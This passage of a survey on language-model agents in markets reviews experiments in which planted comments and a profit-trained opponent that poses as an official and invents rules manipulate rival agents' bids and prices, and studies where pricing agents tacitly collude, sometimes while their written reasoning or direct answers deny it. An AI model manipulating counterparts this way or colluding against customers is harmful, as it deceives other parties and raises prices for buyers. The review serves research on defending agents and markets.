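| Qwen 2.5 72B | −1.60 | −1.94 | −0.35 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −1.85 | −1.89 | −0.04 |

With Gemma 2 9B, the firms went from an average profit of about 0.21 to an average loss of about 0.22. They would lose that much if both charged about 57 cents for a product that costs a dollar to make.

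Larger models were not consistently more robust. Among the Qwen models, the effect rose from 7B to 14B and then fell. A small change in the index also doesn't always indicate robustness. Gemma 2 27B's index barely changed, but its firms were earning next to nothing even without the comment. The larger models did do better in one respect, because most of them stopped cutting prices when profits were close to zero, while the four smallest models pushed the firms into clear losses.

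The attack also lowered the other firms' prices because they reacted to the target's lower price. In markets with two firms, the second firm's price moved 83–99% as much as the target's. A firm that always chose its most profitable reply would match only about 42% of a small price cut. The attacker therefore hurt itself as well as its target, and consumers benefited from the lower prices, at least in the short run. To raise its profits, a firm would need text that made its rival charge more. Some changes in the format and order of prices did raise profits. For Llama 3.1 8B, new formats raised the index by an average of 1.28.

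That last result is less certain than it seems. When Lee and Park reran Llama 3.1 8B without any attack for their control experiments, its index was 0.79, compared with −1.19 in the first set of runs. This gap of almost 2 between the baselines is larger than the effect of the formats. The comment about weak demand had a larger effect than the gap in both sets of runs, lowering the index by 2.76 in the first and 3.88 in the second.

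In the control experiments, Lee and Park also tested whether any added sentence would have the same effect by putting neutral sentences about the market in the same place, with the same label. None of the nine comparisons with the baseline was statistically significant, although the three neutral sentences together lowered Llama's index by 0.74. The comment about weak demand lowered the index by 1.12 to 4.31 more than the neutral sentences did, depending on the model. A simple program that calculated the best price from the demand formula was unaffected because it did not read the comments.

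Lee and Park tested two defences. The first cleans the input by deleting labelled comments and standardising some price formats. With the weak-demand comment, cleaning raised GPT-4o's index from −1.88 to 0.08, still short of its normal 0.61, and brought GPT-4o mini back to its normal level. It worked well partly because the program knew which label to look for. The program did not restore the order of the prices or convert prices written as words.

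The second defence leaves the comment in place but limits the agent's price. The agent could not charge less than its cost, go outside a range of $1.00 to $2.50, or change its price by more than 15% per round. After the same comment, the four small models that Lee and Park tested this way still had indices of −1.70 to −1.89. Their firms made almost no profit but avoided large losses. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with the limits than without them, at −1.09 instead of −0.41. Comments written to undermine the limits were no more harmful than the original one. Without an attack, the limits raised Qwen 2.5 7B's index from −1.52 to 0.84, which is close to monopoly profits and would probably be bad for customers.

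### When a comment is information

An agent that cuts its price after reading that demand is weak may be behaving sensibly. Lee and Park treat this as a framing effect because the agents also received the exact demand formula, which never changed. An agent that trusted the formula had nothing to learn from a comment about demand. This reasoning does not apply, for example, to their comment suggesting that competitors were cutting prices, because a demand formula does not predict what competitors will do.

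In a real market, nobody has the exact formula, and the right response to a report depends on who wrote it. Suppose a firm thinks that demand is equally likely to be weak or strong. An honest analyst reports weak demand 80% of the time when it is weak and 20% of the time when it is strong. If the firm knows that a report of weak demand came from the analyst, it should put the chance of weak demand at 80%. A competitor would publish the same report whatever the truth, so if the firm knows the report came from the competitor, the chance remains 50%. If the author is equally likely to be either one, the report appears 90% of the time when demand is weak and 60% of the time when it is strong, so the firm should put the chance at 60%. An agent makes a mistake if it trusts the report fully and moves to 80%, or if it ignores the report and stays at 50%.

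Deleting all outside text can therefore make an agent perform worse. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) had an agent trade about 100 American stocks using prices from one past October. It earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% when the researchers added fake news but left the prices unchanged. On these figures, reading the news is better than ignoring it if more than about 40% of it is genuine. One month is too short to establish a reliable threshold, but an agent that ignores the news to avoid being misled does give up the benefit of real news. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps earned 5.83% with fake news and had much smaller swings, but it kept only 27% of its money invested on average, so it had less money at risk.

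The same question arises when agents shop. A platform's endorsement may be good evidence of quality, and so may a high position if the shop ranks products by customer satisfaction. Allouah and colleagues assigned both at random, so neither was informative, but the agents had no way of knowing this. Errors are clearest when the right choice does not depend on whether to trust such signals. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

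Detecting whether a comment is manipulative is harder than detecting whether one is present. Lee and Park trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four small models, and these classifiers perfectly separated inputs with an attack from inputs without one. But they had not learned to tell false comments from honest ones, which a pricing agent would need to do.

### Opponents trained only for profit

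A fixed list of attacks shows whether an agent can resist those attacks. A real competitor would keep trying until something worked. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, simulated this with an opponent based on GPT-5.2. The procedure worked like this:

1. The program wrote several variations of the opponent's instructions.
2. The opponent played against the target agent with each version.
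3. The program kept the four versions that earned the most and varied them again, for five rounds in total.

Profit was the only measure of success. Nobody told the opponent to deceive the target or gave it examples of attacks.

In one game, a first-price auction, bidders who each valued the item at 30 could exchange messages before submitting sealed bids. In another, two players divided 100 points after each had incurred a cost of 30, which left 40 points of profit to share. Either player could refuse a deal and get zero. The table gives average profits over 20 games.

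| Target | Opponent's auction profit, before → after training | Opponent's bargaining profit, before → after training | Target's bargaining profit, before → after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.2 → 29.2 | 20.5 → 65.0 | −25.0 → 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 → 20.5 | 21.0 → 64.5 | −24.5 → 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.8 → 24.1 | 21.5 → 57.9 | −17.9 → 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 9.2 → 27.6 | 22.0 → 55.3 | −15.3 → 4.1 |
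| Kimi-K2 | 4.5 → 27.4 | 21.3 → 42.4 | −2.4 → 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 → 16.8 | 20.3 → 39.1 | −13.1 → 9.3 |

Against GPT-OSS-120B, the trained opponent won an item worth 30 while paying less than 1 on average. It changed the target's bid before making its own, as the attacker did in the second-price example.

The bargaining results are the clearest evidence of manipulation, because no outside information could justify accepting a loss when the player could refuse and lose nothing. GPT-5.2's average of −13.1 points includes games in which it refused to deal. Every accepted deal gives the players a combined profit of 40 points, but their averages of 39.1 and −13.1 add up to only 26. This implies that GPT-5.2 refused in about 35% of games and lost about 20 points on average in the others.

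The opponent mostly used tactics such as urgency, false constraints and invented rules. In the auction, for instance, it posed as an official and claimed that only very low bids were valid. Wang and colleagues distinguish these tactics from typical prompt injections, but some of their published examples contain instructions disguised as official notices. The distinction matters for defence because a filter that looks for commands may miss a false statement about the rules. An agent that checks what it reads against its original instructions could reject both commands and false statements.

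As a defence, Wang and colleagues gave each target model a selection of its worst games and had it write a short list of lessons, which they added to its prompt. All six models then made a profit in the bargaining game, but each earned less than 10 points, when an equal split would have given it 20. In the auction, the opponent no longer made a profit of 25 or more in any game. These tests used the same opponent whose play had led to the lessons. Preliminary results suggested that the defence still worked in most cases when the researchers trained new opponents against the improved agents, though some cases needed further rounds of training.

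### Evidence from real markets

Criminals already write text for agents to read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text designed to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. In late November 2026, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reported that AI assistants were steering shoppers to sites created by scammers. A convincing fake shop can fool an agent without prompt injection.

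Neither report describes a firm changing a competitor's bid or price. Lee and Park say their simulations do not show that firms do this in practice. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of agents that trade and make payments, lists market manipulation among five main types of threat. It identifies 12 ways in which a failure in one part of such a system can cause harm in another, but describes some as more speculative because there are few direct demonstrations.

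The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a seller can mistake a manipulated bid for an ordinary low one. The principal can more easily notice the manipulation, at least in a second-price auction, where it knows the right bid. In a first-price auction, the principal would also have to check what its agent had read.

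## Collusion among language model agents

A manipulative message changes a rival's bid without the rival's consent. Bidders can also agree to change their bids together, and strategy-proofness does not prevent this, because it only ensures that nobody gains by misreporting alone. A mechanism is group strategy-proof if no coalition can gain by misreporting together, meaning that no joint misreport makes at least one member better off and none worse off. For a coalition C, let v_C be its members' true preferences, r_C any other reports they might send, and s the reports of everyone else. The mechanism fails if, for some coalition and some reports,

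u(f(r_C, s), vᵢ) ≥ u(f(v_C, s), vᵢ) for every member i, with a strict inequality for at least one member.

The second-price auction fails this test.

### A ring that enforces itself

Suppose Fir, Hazel and Ivy value an item at 100, 90 and 40. If all three bid truthfully in a second-price auction, Fir wins, pays 90 and gains 10. If Hazel stays out, Fir pays 40 and gains 60. Hazel gains nothing from the auction either way, so the pair is 50 better off, and Fir can give Hazel a share of that.

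A weaker version of group strategy-proofness rules out only coalitions in which every member gains. The second-price auction satisfies it as long as bidders cannot pay each other, since only one of them can win. Like the auction, deferred acceptance fails the stricter version. In the earlier school example, Ben could get Ana into her first choice by listing only Park, the school he would have been assigned anyway.

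Economists call a group like Fir and Hazel a bidding ring. Rings often break up because members cheat, but the temptation to cheat depends on the payment rule. In the table, Ivy never bids more than 40.

| | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Fir's bid | 100 | 41 |
| Fir's gain if Hazel stays out | 60 | 59 |
| Bid Hazel would need to win | 101 | 42 |
| Hazel's gain from breaking the agreement | −10 | 48 |

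In the second-price auction, Fir can bid its full value and still pay only 40. Hazel would have to pay 100 to win, so it has no reason to break the agreement. In the first-price auction, Fir saves money only by bidding low, which lets Hazel outbid it at a low price. To prevent this, Fir would have to promise Hazel at least 48, leaving Fir with 11, hardly more than the 10 it would earn by bidding 90 in open competition. The payment rule that makes honest bidding safe for each bidder therefore also makes a ring easier to sustain.

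### How repetition can replace an agreement

Sellers that compete repeatedly may be able to keep prices high without an agreement. In this tacit collusion, each seller holds its price because it expects a cut to lose it more in future profits than it would gain now. Price competition resembles a first-price auction in reverse. The lowest price attracts the most customers, so each seller is tempted to undercut the others, as Hazel was tempted to outbid Fir.

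Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a month if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the other earns 16 for one month, after which its rival charges the competitive price forever. Let δ be what one dollar next month is worth to the seller today, so that a patient seller has a δ close to 1. Keeping the price high is better if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 6δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (16 − 10)/(16 − 6) = 0.6.

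*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives this threshold for two sellers and extends it to a rival that does not always notice a price cut. If the rival notices only half the time, the threshold in the example rises to 6/(6 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.75. Tacit collusion therefore requires patient sellers that can observe each other's prices.

Researchers usually measure the outcome with the profit index described earlier, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. The index can mislead when prices are very high. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied a market with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. If all four charged about 2.71, so many customers would buy nothing that the sellers would earn no more than at 1.33. The index would be zero at both prices, so Lee also measured prices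 directly.

### Pricing agents that cannot talk to each other

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last revised August 2026) reports the best-known pricing experiments with language models. Two firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make, and each firm's agent set a price in each of 300 periods. The agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with plans and insights it had written in the previous period. It was not given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a program, and the agents could not exchange messages. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

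The researchers compared two prompts. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The "cautious" prompt also told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The "aggressive" prompt mentioned risky options and said that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation.

GPT-4 agents set prices above the competitive level with both prompts, in 21 runs each. The aggressive prompt produced an average price of 1.69. The cautious prompt produced higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level. The extra information in the aggressive prompt does not explain the difference, because agents with either prompt answered correctly when the researchers asked whether lower prices sell more. A principal could therefore raise prices considerably without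 intending to by adding a harmless-looking sentence about protecting profits.

Telling the agents to care less about the future did not lower prices, although in theory it should make a price cut more attractive. When Fish and colleagues added to the aggressive prompt that earlier profits are better than later ones, the average price stayed at 1.69. The agents also expressed concern about price wars 1.8 times as often in their plans.

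In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with the cautious prompt and GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. The average price was 1.79, above the competitive level. Each firm earned 27.2 per period, more than the 22.3 under competition but well below the 33.8 under monopoly, which gives an index of 0.43. If both firms had charged 1.79 throughout, they would have earned about 32.5 each under the demand formula. Their prices must therefore have differed from each other or varied between runs in ways that lowered their profits.

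Fish and colleagues also looked for evidence that the threat of a price war kept prices high. Of 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they reset finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set its price again. The new price was 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. The procedure also erased the agent's insights, but this cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

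The agents' reactions to each other are weaker evidence of collusion. After a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the cautious prompt cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period, and one with the aggressive prompt by about 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues interpret this as consistent with reward and punishment. But with this demand formula, a seller that chose the most profitable reply to the competitor's last price would cut its own by about 4 cents, so ordinary competition could produce a larger reaction than they measured.

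### Repeated auctions and sellers who can talk

The same researchers tested GPT-4 in repeated first-price auctions in March 2024. Two bidders valued the item equally, and after each auction they learned what bid would have been enough to win. In a single auction of this kind, both bid their full value in equilibrium and neither makes a profit. The researchers used two prompts, one reminding the agents that lower bids mean higher profits when they win, and the other that higher bids win more often.

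With the reminder about profits, each bidder earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, leaving the seller with about 77%. With the reminder about winning, each earned 0.6%. Perfect collusion would have given each bidder 50%, so even the bidders reminded about profits obtained less than a quarter of the possible gain. The prompt also favoured low bids. The result shows that a small change in wording can cost the seller almost a quarter of its revenue, but it is weaker evidence that the bidders had found a way to deter each other from bidding more.

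These agents could communicate only through their bids or prices, but Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers exchange messages in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Five sellers with costs of $80 per lot faced five buyers who valued each lot at $100, and each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The researchers used GPT-4.1 and ran ten sessions with messages and ten without.

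The sellers who could communicate asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more similar over time. They traded at an average of $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages, but their total profit was $451 instead of $613. Dividing these profits by the average gain per trade suggests that communicating sellers made roughly 43 trades per session and the others 79, out of a possible 150. The communicating sellers had agreed to ask for more than many buyers were willing to pay. The margins of error for total profit overlap, so the difference may be partly due to chance, but the experiment provides no evidence that communication increased the sellers' profit.

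In Agrawal and colleagues' market, all five buyers want to buy and all five sellers want to sell at any price between $80 and $100. Standard theory therefore does not single out $90, which they treat as the competitive price because it is halfway between costs and values. A price of $91 may simply mean that sellers bargained well. The messages and the convergence of asking prices are better evidence of coordination than the price.

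Pressure from a principal had a larger effect than communication. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission agents that did not maintain healthy margins, the average price rose to $96.26, though total profit fell to $378. Without this pressure, an overseer that monitored messages and threatened to revoke trading licences lowered the price to $86.24. Under both threats, the price was $96.16, so the overseer had almost no effect.

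### Different sellers and different information

Tacit collusion requires patience and observation, so it should weaken when one seller lacks either. Keppo and colleagues tested this in a market like the one used with GPT-4, with agents running on a 32-billion-parameter open model based on DeepSeek-R1. The prompt told patient agents to value next period's profit at 95% of this period's and short-sighted agents to ignore future profit. Each row summarises ten runs.

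| The two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |

The results match the theory well, except that a difference in model size had little effect. The larger model tended to hold a steady price, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

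Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens with more sellers and does not emerge with five. Their percentages understate how high prices remained, because they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price is lower when there are more. The last column instead uses the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated with the same demand formula.

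| Patient sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

With three sellers, prices reached the monopoly level for their market. With five, the sellers did not settle on a common price within 1,000 periods, but on average even their lowest final price was well above the competitive level. Adding competitors therefore made high prices less stable but did not eliminate them.

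Sellers can keep prices high even when they use different models. Lee ran markets with four sellers, using inexpensive models from four companies with as little reasoning as each allowed. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, the profit index was 0.79. It was 0.72 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.24 with a DeepSeek model and no higher than zero with GPT-5 nano. On average, the index in mixed markets did not differ significantly from the index in single-model markets, although it was lower when all four models competed together.

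In mixed markets, the Gemini agents set the highest prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents, which charged a few cents less and took some of Gemini's customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five, which gave its rivals little reason to keep their prices up.

The information agents see can matter more than the number of agents. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) mostly studies identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that set a price every period after reading the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices so high that customers received only 15% of the total gains from trade. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results and revised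 their pricing every 25 or 50 periods left customers with 95%.

The researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products to find out which difference mattered. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price index, and so did summarising the history. Having agents choose a range of prices with probabilities, instead of a single price, made no difference. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

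Hiding rivals' prices from agents does not always protect customers, though. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because the rival kept charging even more. The agent ended up with 71% of the profit.

### Telling agents not to collude

Three experiments that instructed agents not to collude produced different results. In one, Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5 mini agents to avoid collusion without explaining how. The average price for two patient agents fell from $2.31 to $1.04, below the competitive price of $1.47. At $1.04, each firm would earn about a tenth of its competitive profit, so a principal would have a strong reason to remove the instruction.

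*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1. The cautious prompt again led to higher prices than the aggressive one, though prices were generally lower than with GPT-4. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not all the way to the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a new competitor that priced at random lowered them further.

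In the third experiment, which Lee describes, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had pairs of agents choose how much to produce. A ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but external enforcement did. The experiments used different models and markets, so their results do not contradict each other. But they show that a regulator cannot predict how a sentence in a prompt will affect a model without testing it on that model. Changing the payoffs is safer because the principal then also wants its agent to comply.

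### One person among the agents

A seller that sets its own prices instead of using an agent could also disrupt collusion between agents. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) studied this mathematically in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*. In their model, the cheapest of N sellers gets all the customers, costs are zero and the highest possible price is 1. The agents use fixed policies that form an equilibrium, so no seller can gain by changing its policy alone. Then one person takes over from an agent and prices well enough to have almost no regret, in the sense used earlier for bidding agents.

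The argument is easiest to follow with ten agents that share the profit equally at a price of 1:

1. Each agent earns 0.1 per round. Since the policies form an equilibrium, the person who replaces one of them cannot earn more than that.
2. A person with no regret does at least as well as with any fixed price. A fixed price of 0.5 would therefore also have earned at most 0.1, so the other nine sellers can all have charged more than 0.5 at most 20% of the time.
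3. By the same reasoning, they can all have charged more than 0.2 at most half the time.
4. Adding up these limits for every price gives an average market price of at most 0.1 × (1 + ln 10), or about 0.33.

In general, if a seller with no more than the median profit switches in this way, the average price is at most (1 + ln N)/N. This limit is 0.06 for 100 sellers, but 0.85 for two, which hardly restricts the price. If M sellers switch, the limit is M/e^(M−1) regardless of the agents' policies, which is about 0.09 when five switch.

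The result for a single person assumes that the agents keep the same policies. Collina and colleagues also proved that if agents can adapt to who has switched, prices can stay high however many sellers there are. Language model agents adapt to their rivals, at least to some extent. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, an agent faced a simple program that raised its price after a sale and lowered it otherwise. The agent matched the program's price every time, which drove both sellers' prices to the maximum within 21 periods. A person who followed the program's rule would have raised prices instead of lowering them.

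### Collusion or poor optimisation

Buyers pay the same high price whether sellers are colluding or making mistakes, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding rivals' prices could make it harder for colluding sellers to punish price cuts, but it would not help an agent that misjudges demand.

Some high prices are clearly mistakes. The GPT-5 nano agents that Lee tested drifted above the monopoly price, where everyone would have earned more by charging less. The patient GPT-5 mini agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment charged an average of $2.31, 57% above the competitive price. Two sellers charging that much would earn only 14% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. Judged by price alone, they would look like a more successful cartel than two sellers charging $1.80, who would earn much more.

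Mistakes do not explain everything, however. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all of its test runs when it had no competitor, so it could learn about demand from its own sales. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) makes a related argument about GPT-4 firms that chose both their investments and their output. It reports investments close to the competitive equilibrium but prices 12–32% above it, and concludes that the firms were colluding, not struggling to optimise. That conclusion is too strong for three experiments with five firms, since a model can handle one decision well and another badly.

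A general tendency to cooperate is a third possibility. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated too much in simple economic games and responded little to incentives. It also set higher prices than versions trained on examples of self-interested or moral choices. When the prompt emphasised competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price, while the original still charged slightly more. If GPT-4o sets high prices because it tends to cooperate, the threat of a price war is not necessary to sustain them.

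In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) likewise found that Gemini agents often referred to fairness in their reasoning when they cooperated. But their published prompt for cooperative play explained the benefits of cooperating and suggested how to signal cooperation and punish rivals who did not join in. When prompted to maximise only the current round's payoff, the agents settled at the competitive equilibrium.

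Researchers have had a similar debate about Q-learning, in which a program learns the value of each action through trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) showed that algorithms can jointly set high prices because they are slow to discover how profitable the competitive action is. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) calls collusion "spurious" when the algorithms have no memory of past prices and therefore cannot punish rivals. Even a price drop after a rival's cut is not conclusive evidence of punishment, because, according to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same pattern.

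A better test is whether undercutting is profitable once the rival has had time to respond. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) applied a version of this test to a more advanced learning algorithm. In 36% of simulations, the rival's punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, the gain from a cut was typically only hundredths of a percent, so the algorithm could learn little from trying one.

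The reset procedure that Fish and colleagues developed would allow a similar test with language models. A researcher could return to a period with high prices, make one agent undercut the other and compare that agent's total profit over the following periods with its profit in the original run. If undercutting consistently raised profit, the threat of punishment could not be keeping prices high. There is strong evidence that language model agents often charge more than the competitive price, but until such results are available, only suggestive evidence that they deter each other from charging less.

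### What stated reasoning proves

Agents' written plans provide some evidence about why they set high prices. The experiment with replaced plans showed that a sentence about price wars can raise the price an agent sets, so at least some of the text affects behavior. But the plans may not show every cause, because fewer than 0.3% of the original sentences mentioned a price war, and most high prices came without such a mention.

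*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that altering a reasoning model's internal activity made its profit gain range from almost competitive to highly collusive, but its written reasoning looked equally collusive throughout. Bichler and colleagues found that written reasoning does vary with what agents see. Agents with full price histories usually referred to the rival in their plans, while agents with summaries of their own results mostly discussed which prices had been profitable. An auditor can use such text to decide what to test but should not clear an agent because its plans don't look collusive.

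Asking the agent directly is even less informative. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead a seller to collude. It said it would not, although models from the same family had kept prices high in their experiments.

### Parallel prices and the law

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors to fix prices, not high prices as such. Lee notes that this makes it unclear how the law applies when agents reach high prices that no person intended. A prosecutor has more evidence of an agreement if sellers' agents exchange messages about prices, as in the double auctions, than if each agent only observes the others' public prices.

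Authorities can also restrict the information that pricing software uses. Keppo and colleagues cite the US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The proposed judgment, published in 2026, targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information. The researchers' experiment supports the idea that less information about rivals can lower prices, but it hid past prices, which are often public in real markets.

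In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior official responsible for criminal enforcement at the Department of Justice's antitrust division, warned that "'the model did it' is not compliance", in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote. He said a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology.

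## One owner with many agents, many owners with one model

In some auctions, a single firm can gain an advantage similar to a cartel's by entering as several bidders, and software makes this easy because an owner can copy an agent as often as it likes. Copying can also make a market less diverse than it looks, because if many firms run copies of the same model, their agents may make the same choices and the same mistakes.

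### Bidding under two names

A false-name bid is a bid that a participant submits under an additional identity. A mechanism is false-name-proof if no participant ever gains by using more than one identity. In the earlier notation, for any reports r₁, …, rₖ that a participant might send under k names,

u(f(v, s), v) ≥ u(f(r₁, …, rₖ, s), v),

where u now counts everything that the names win and pay. With k = 1 this is ordinary strategy-proofness, so false-name-proofness is the stricter condition.

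A second-price auction for one item satisfies it, because an extra bid can only raise the price the participant pays. Auctions for several goods are more vulnerable. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price rule to such sales. It chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each winner the loss it causes the others:

payment = (highest total value the others could have had without the winner) − (total value the others get with the winner there).

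When one item is for sale, the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder that uses only one name does best by bidding truthfully, because its payoff is the total value of the allocation minus an amount that its own bid cannot change.

Suppose a seller offers two goods that are worthless separately. An honest bidder values the pair at 10 and an attacker values it at 8. If both bid truthfully, the honest bidder wins and pays 8. But suppose the attacker enters under two names, each bidding 9 for a different good:

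1. The two bids add up to 18, which is more than 10, so both names win.
2. Without the first name, the honest bidder would have won, and the others' total value would have been 10. With the first name there, the others get 9, the second name's bid. The first name therefore pays 1.
3. The second name also pays 1, for the same reason.
4. The attacker pays 2 for a pair worth 8 and gains 6.

The seller's revenue falls from 8 to 2, and the goods go to the bidder that values them less. The attack works because each name's bid lowers the other's price. If the names bid 6 each, they would pay 4 each and the attacker would gain nothing.

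The attack can also backfire, as *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) points out. If the attacker's rivals were two bidders who each wanted one of the goods and valued it at 7, the attacker would pay 14 under its two names for a pair worth 8. An attacker that can abandon a name afterwards takes less risk. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a bidder that wants only good B, which it values at $20. One rival bids $100 for A and B together, and another bids $40 for A. The bidder offers $100 for A under one name and $60 for B under another. It wins A for $40 and B for nothing, then abandons the first name without paying for A.

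### What false-name-proof rules give up

According to *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, a participant in a VCG auction cannot gain from false names if the other bidders' combined valuation is submodular, meaning that a good adds less value the more goods they already have. The honest bidder in the example breaks this condition, since one good is worth nothing to it and the second adds 10. However, sellers often use these auctions because some goods are worth more together.

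The simplest alternative is to sell everything as one lot in a second-price auction. The Minimal Bundle auction, which Conitzer and Yokoo also describe, is more flexible. When each bidder wants one particular bundle, it considers bids from highest to lowest and accepts each one whose goods are still available. Each winner pays the highest rival bid for a bundle that overlaps its own. In the example, the honest bidder's 10 comes before either 9, so that bidder wins both goods. If the two names bid 11 each, they would win but pay 10 each, a total of 20 for a pair worth 8.

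This protection can make the allocation inefficient. If two real customers each valued one good at 9, the Minimal Bundle auction would still give both goods to the bidder who offered 10, although the customers' combined value is 18. The auctioneer sees the same three bids whether the 9s come from one attacker or two customers, so it cannot stop the attacker without also rejecting the customers' bids.

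No false-name-proof auction for combinations of goods is always efficient. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, no such auction with m goods can guarantee more than 2/(m+1) of the highest possible value. This limit is two-thirds with two goods and one-fifth with nine, though these worst cases may be rare.

Voting rules have to give up more to be false-name-proof. Under majority rule, one voter with enough names can always win. With two options, the best false-name-proof rule elects an option if every vote is for it and otherwise tosses a coin. If 100 voters want A and one wants B, A's chance is only 50%. With more than two options, the best rule draws two at random, regardless of the votes, and applies the same procedure to them.

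Votes can count for more if names cost something. In Wagman and Conitzer (2008), *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, each voter's first vote is free and every additional one costs c, where electing the voter's favourite is worth 1. If both options receive votes and A is ahead, the best rule is

chance that A wins = min(1, ½ + c × A's lead).

With c = 0.15, A wins 65% of the time with a lead of one vote, 80% with a lead of two, and always with a lead of four. An extra vote never adds more than 0.15 to A's chance, so nobody gains by buying one. Close results become rarer as the electorate grows, so the majority's choice almost always wins a large election.

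Voters can still manipulate this rule by sharing the cost of an extra vote. In a 2–2 tie, A's two supporters can buy one for 0.075 each, and it is worth 0.15 to each of them. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that prevents this, but votes have only a weak effect on its result. If c is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring A, the rule elects the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

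### Counting the owners behind the agents

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, accounts far outnumbered their owners. The security company Wiz gained access to the site's database through a configuration error. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the database contained only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit registrations, so a simple program could have registered millions more. It also did not check whether an account belonged to an agent or to a person posing as one.

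The ratio is only a rough guide to how many agents each person ran. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes linking an agent to a human operator as optional, so some owners may be missing from the count. The average of 88 could also come from most people running dozens of agents or from a few running hundreds of thousands. Moltbook is not a market, so the figures show that mass registration is easy but not that anyone has used it to win an auction.

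An owner's share of the identities in a market can matter more than how many the owner has. In *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, Nag (2025) studied an exchange where truthful reporting becomes almost optimal in large markets, because each identity has little influence on prices. Nag proved that the same is true for owners only if the largest owner's share of identities shrinks towards zero as the market grows. An owner with 88 agents has almost no influence in a market of 1.5 million agents but could have a lot in a market of 880.

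### Similar by default or similar for gain

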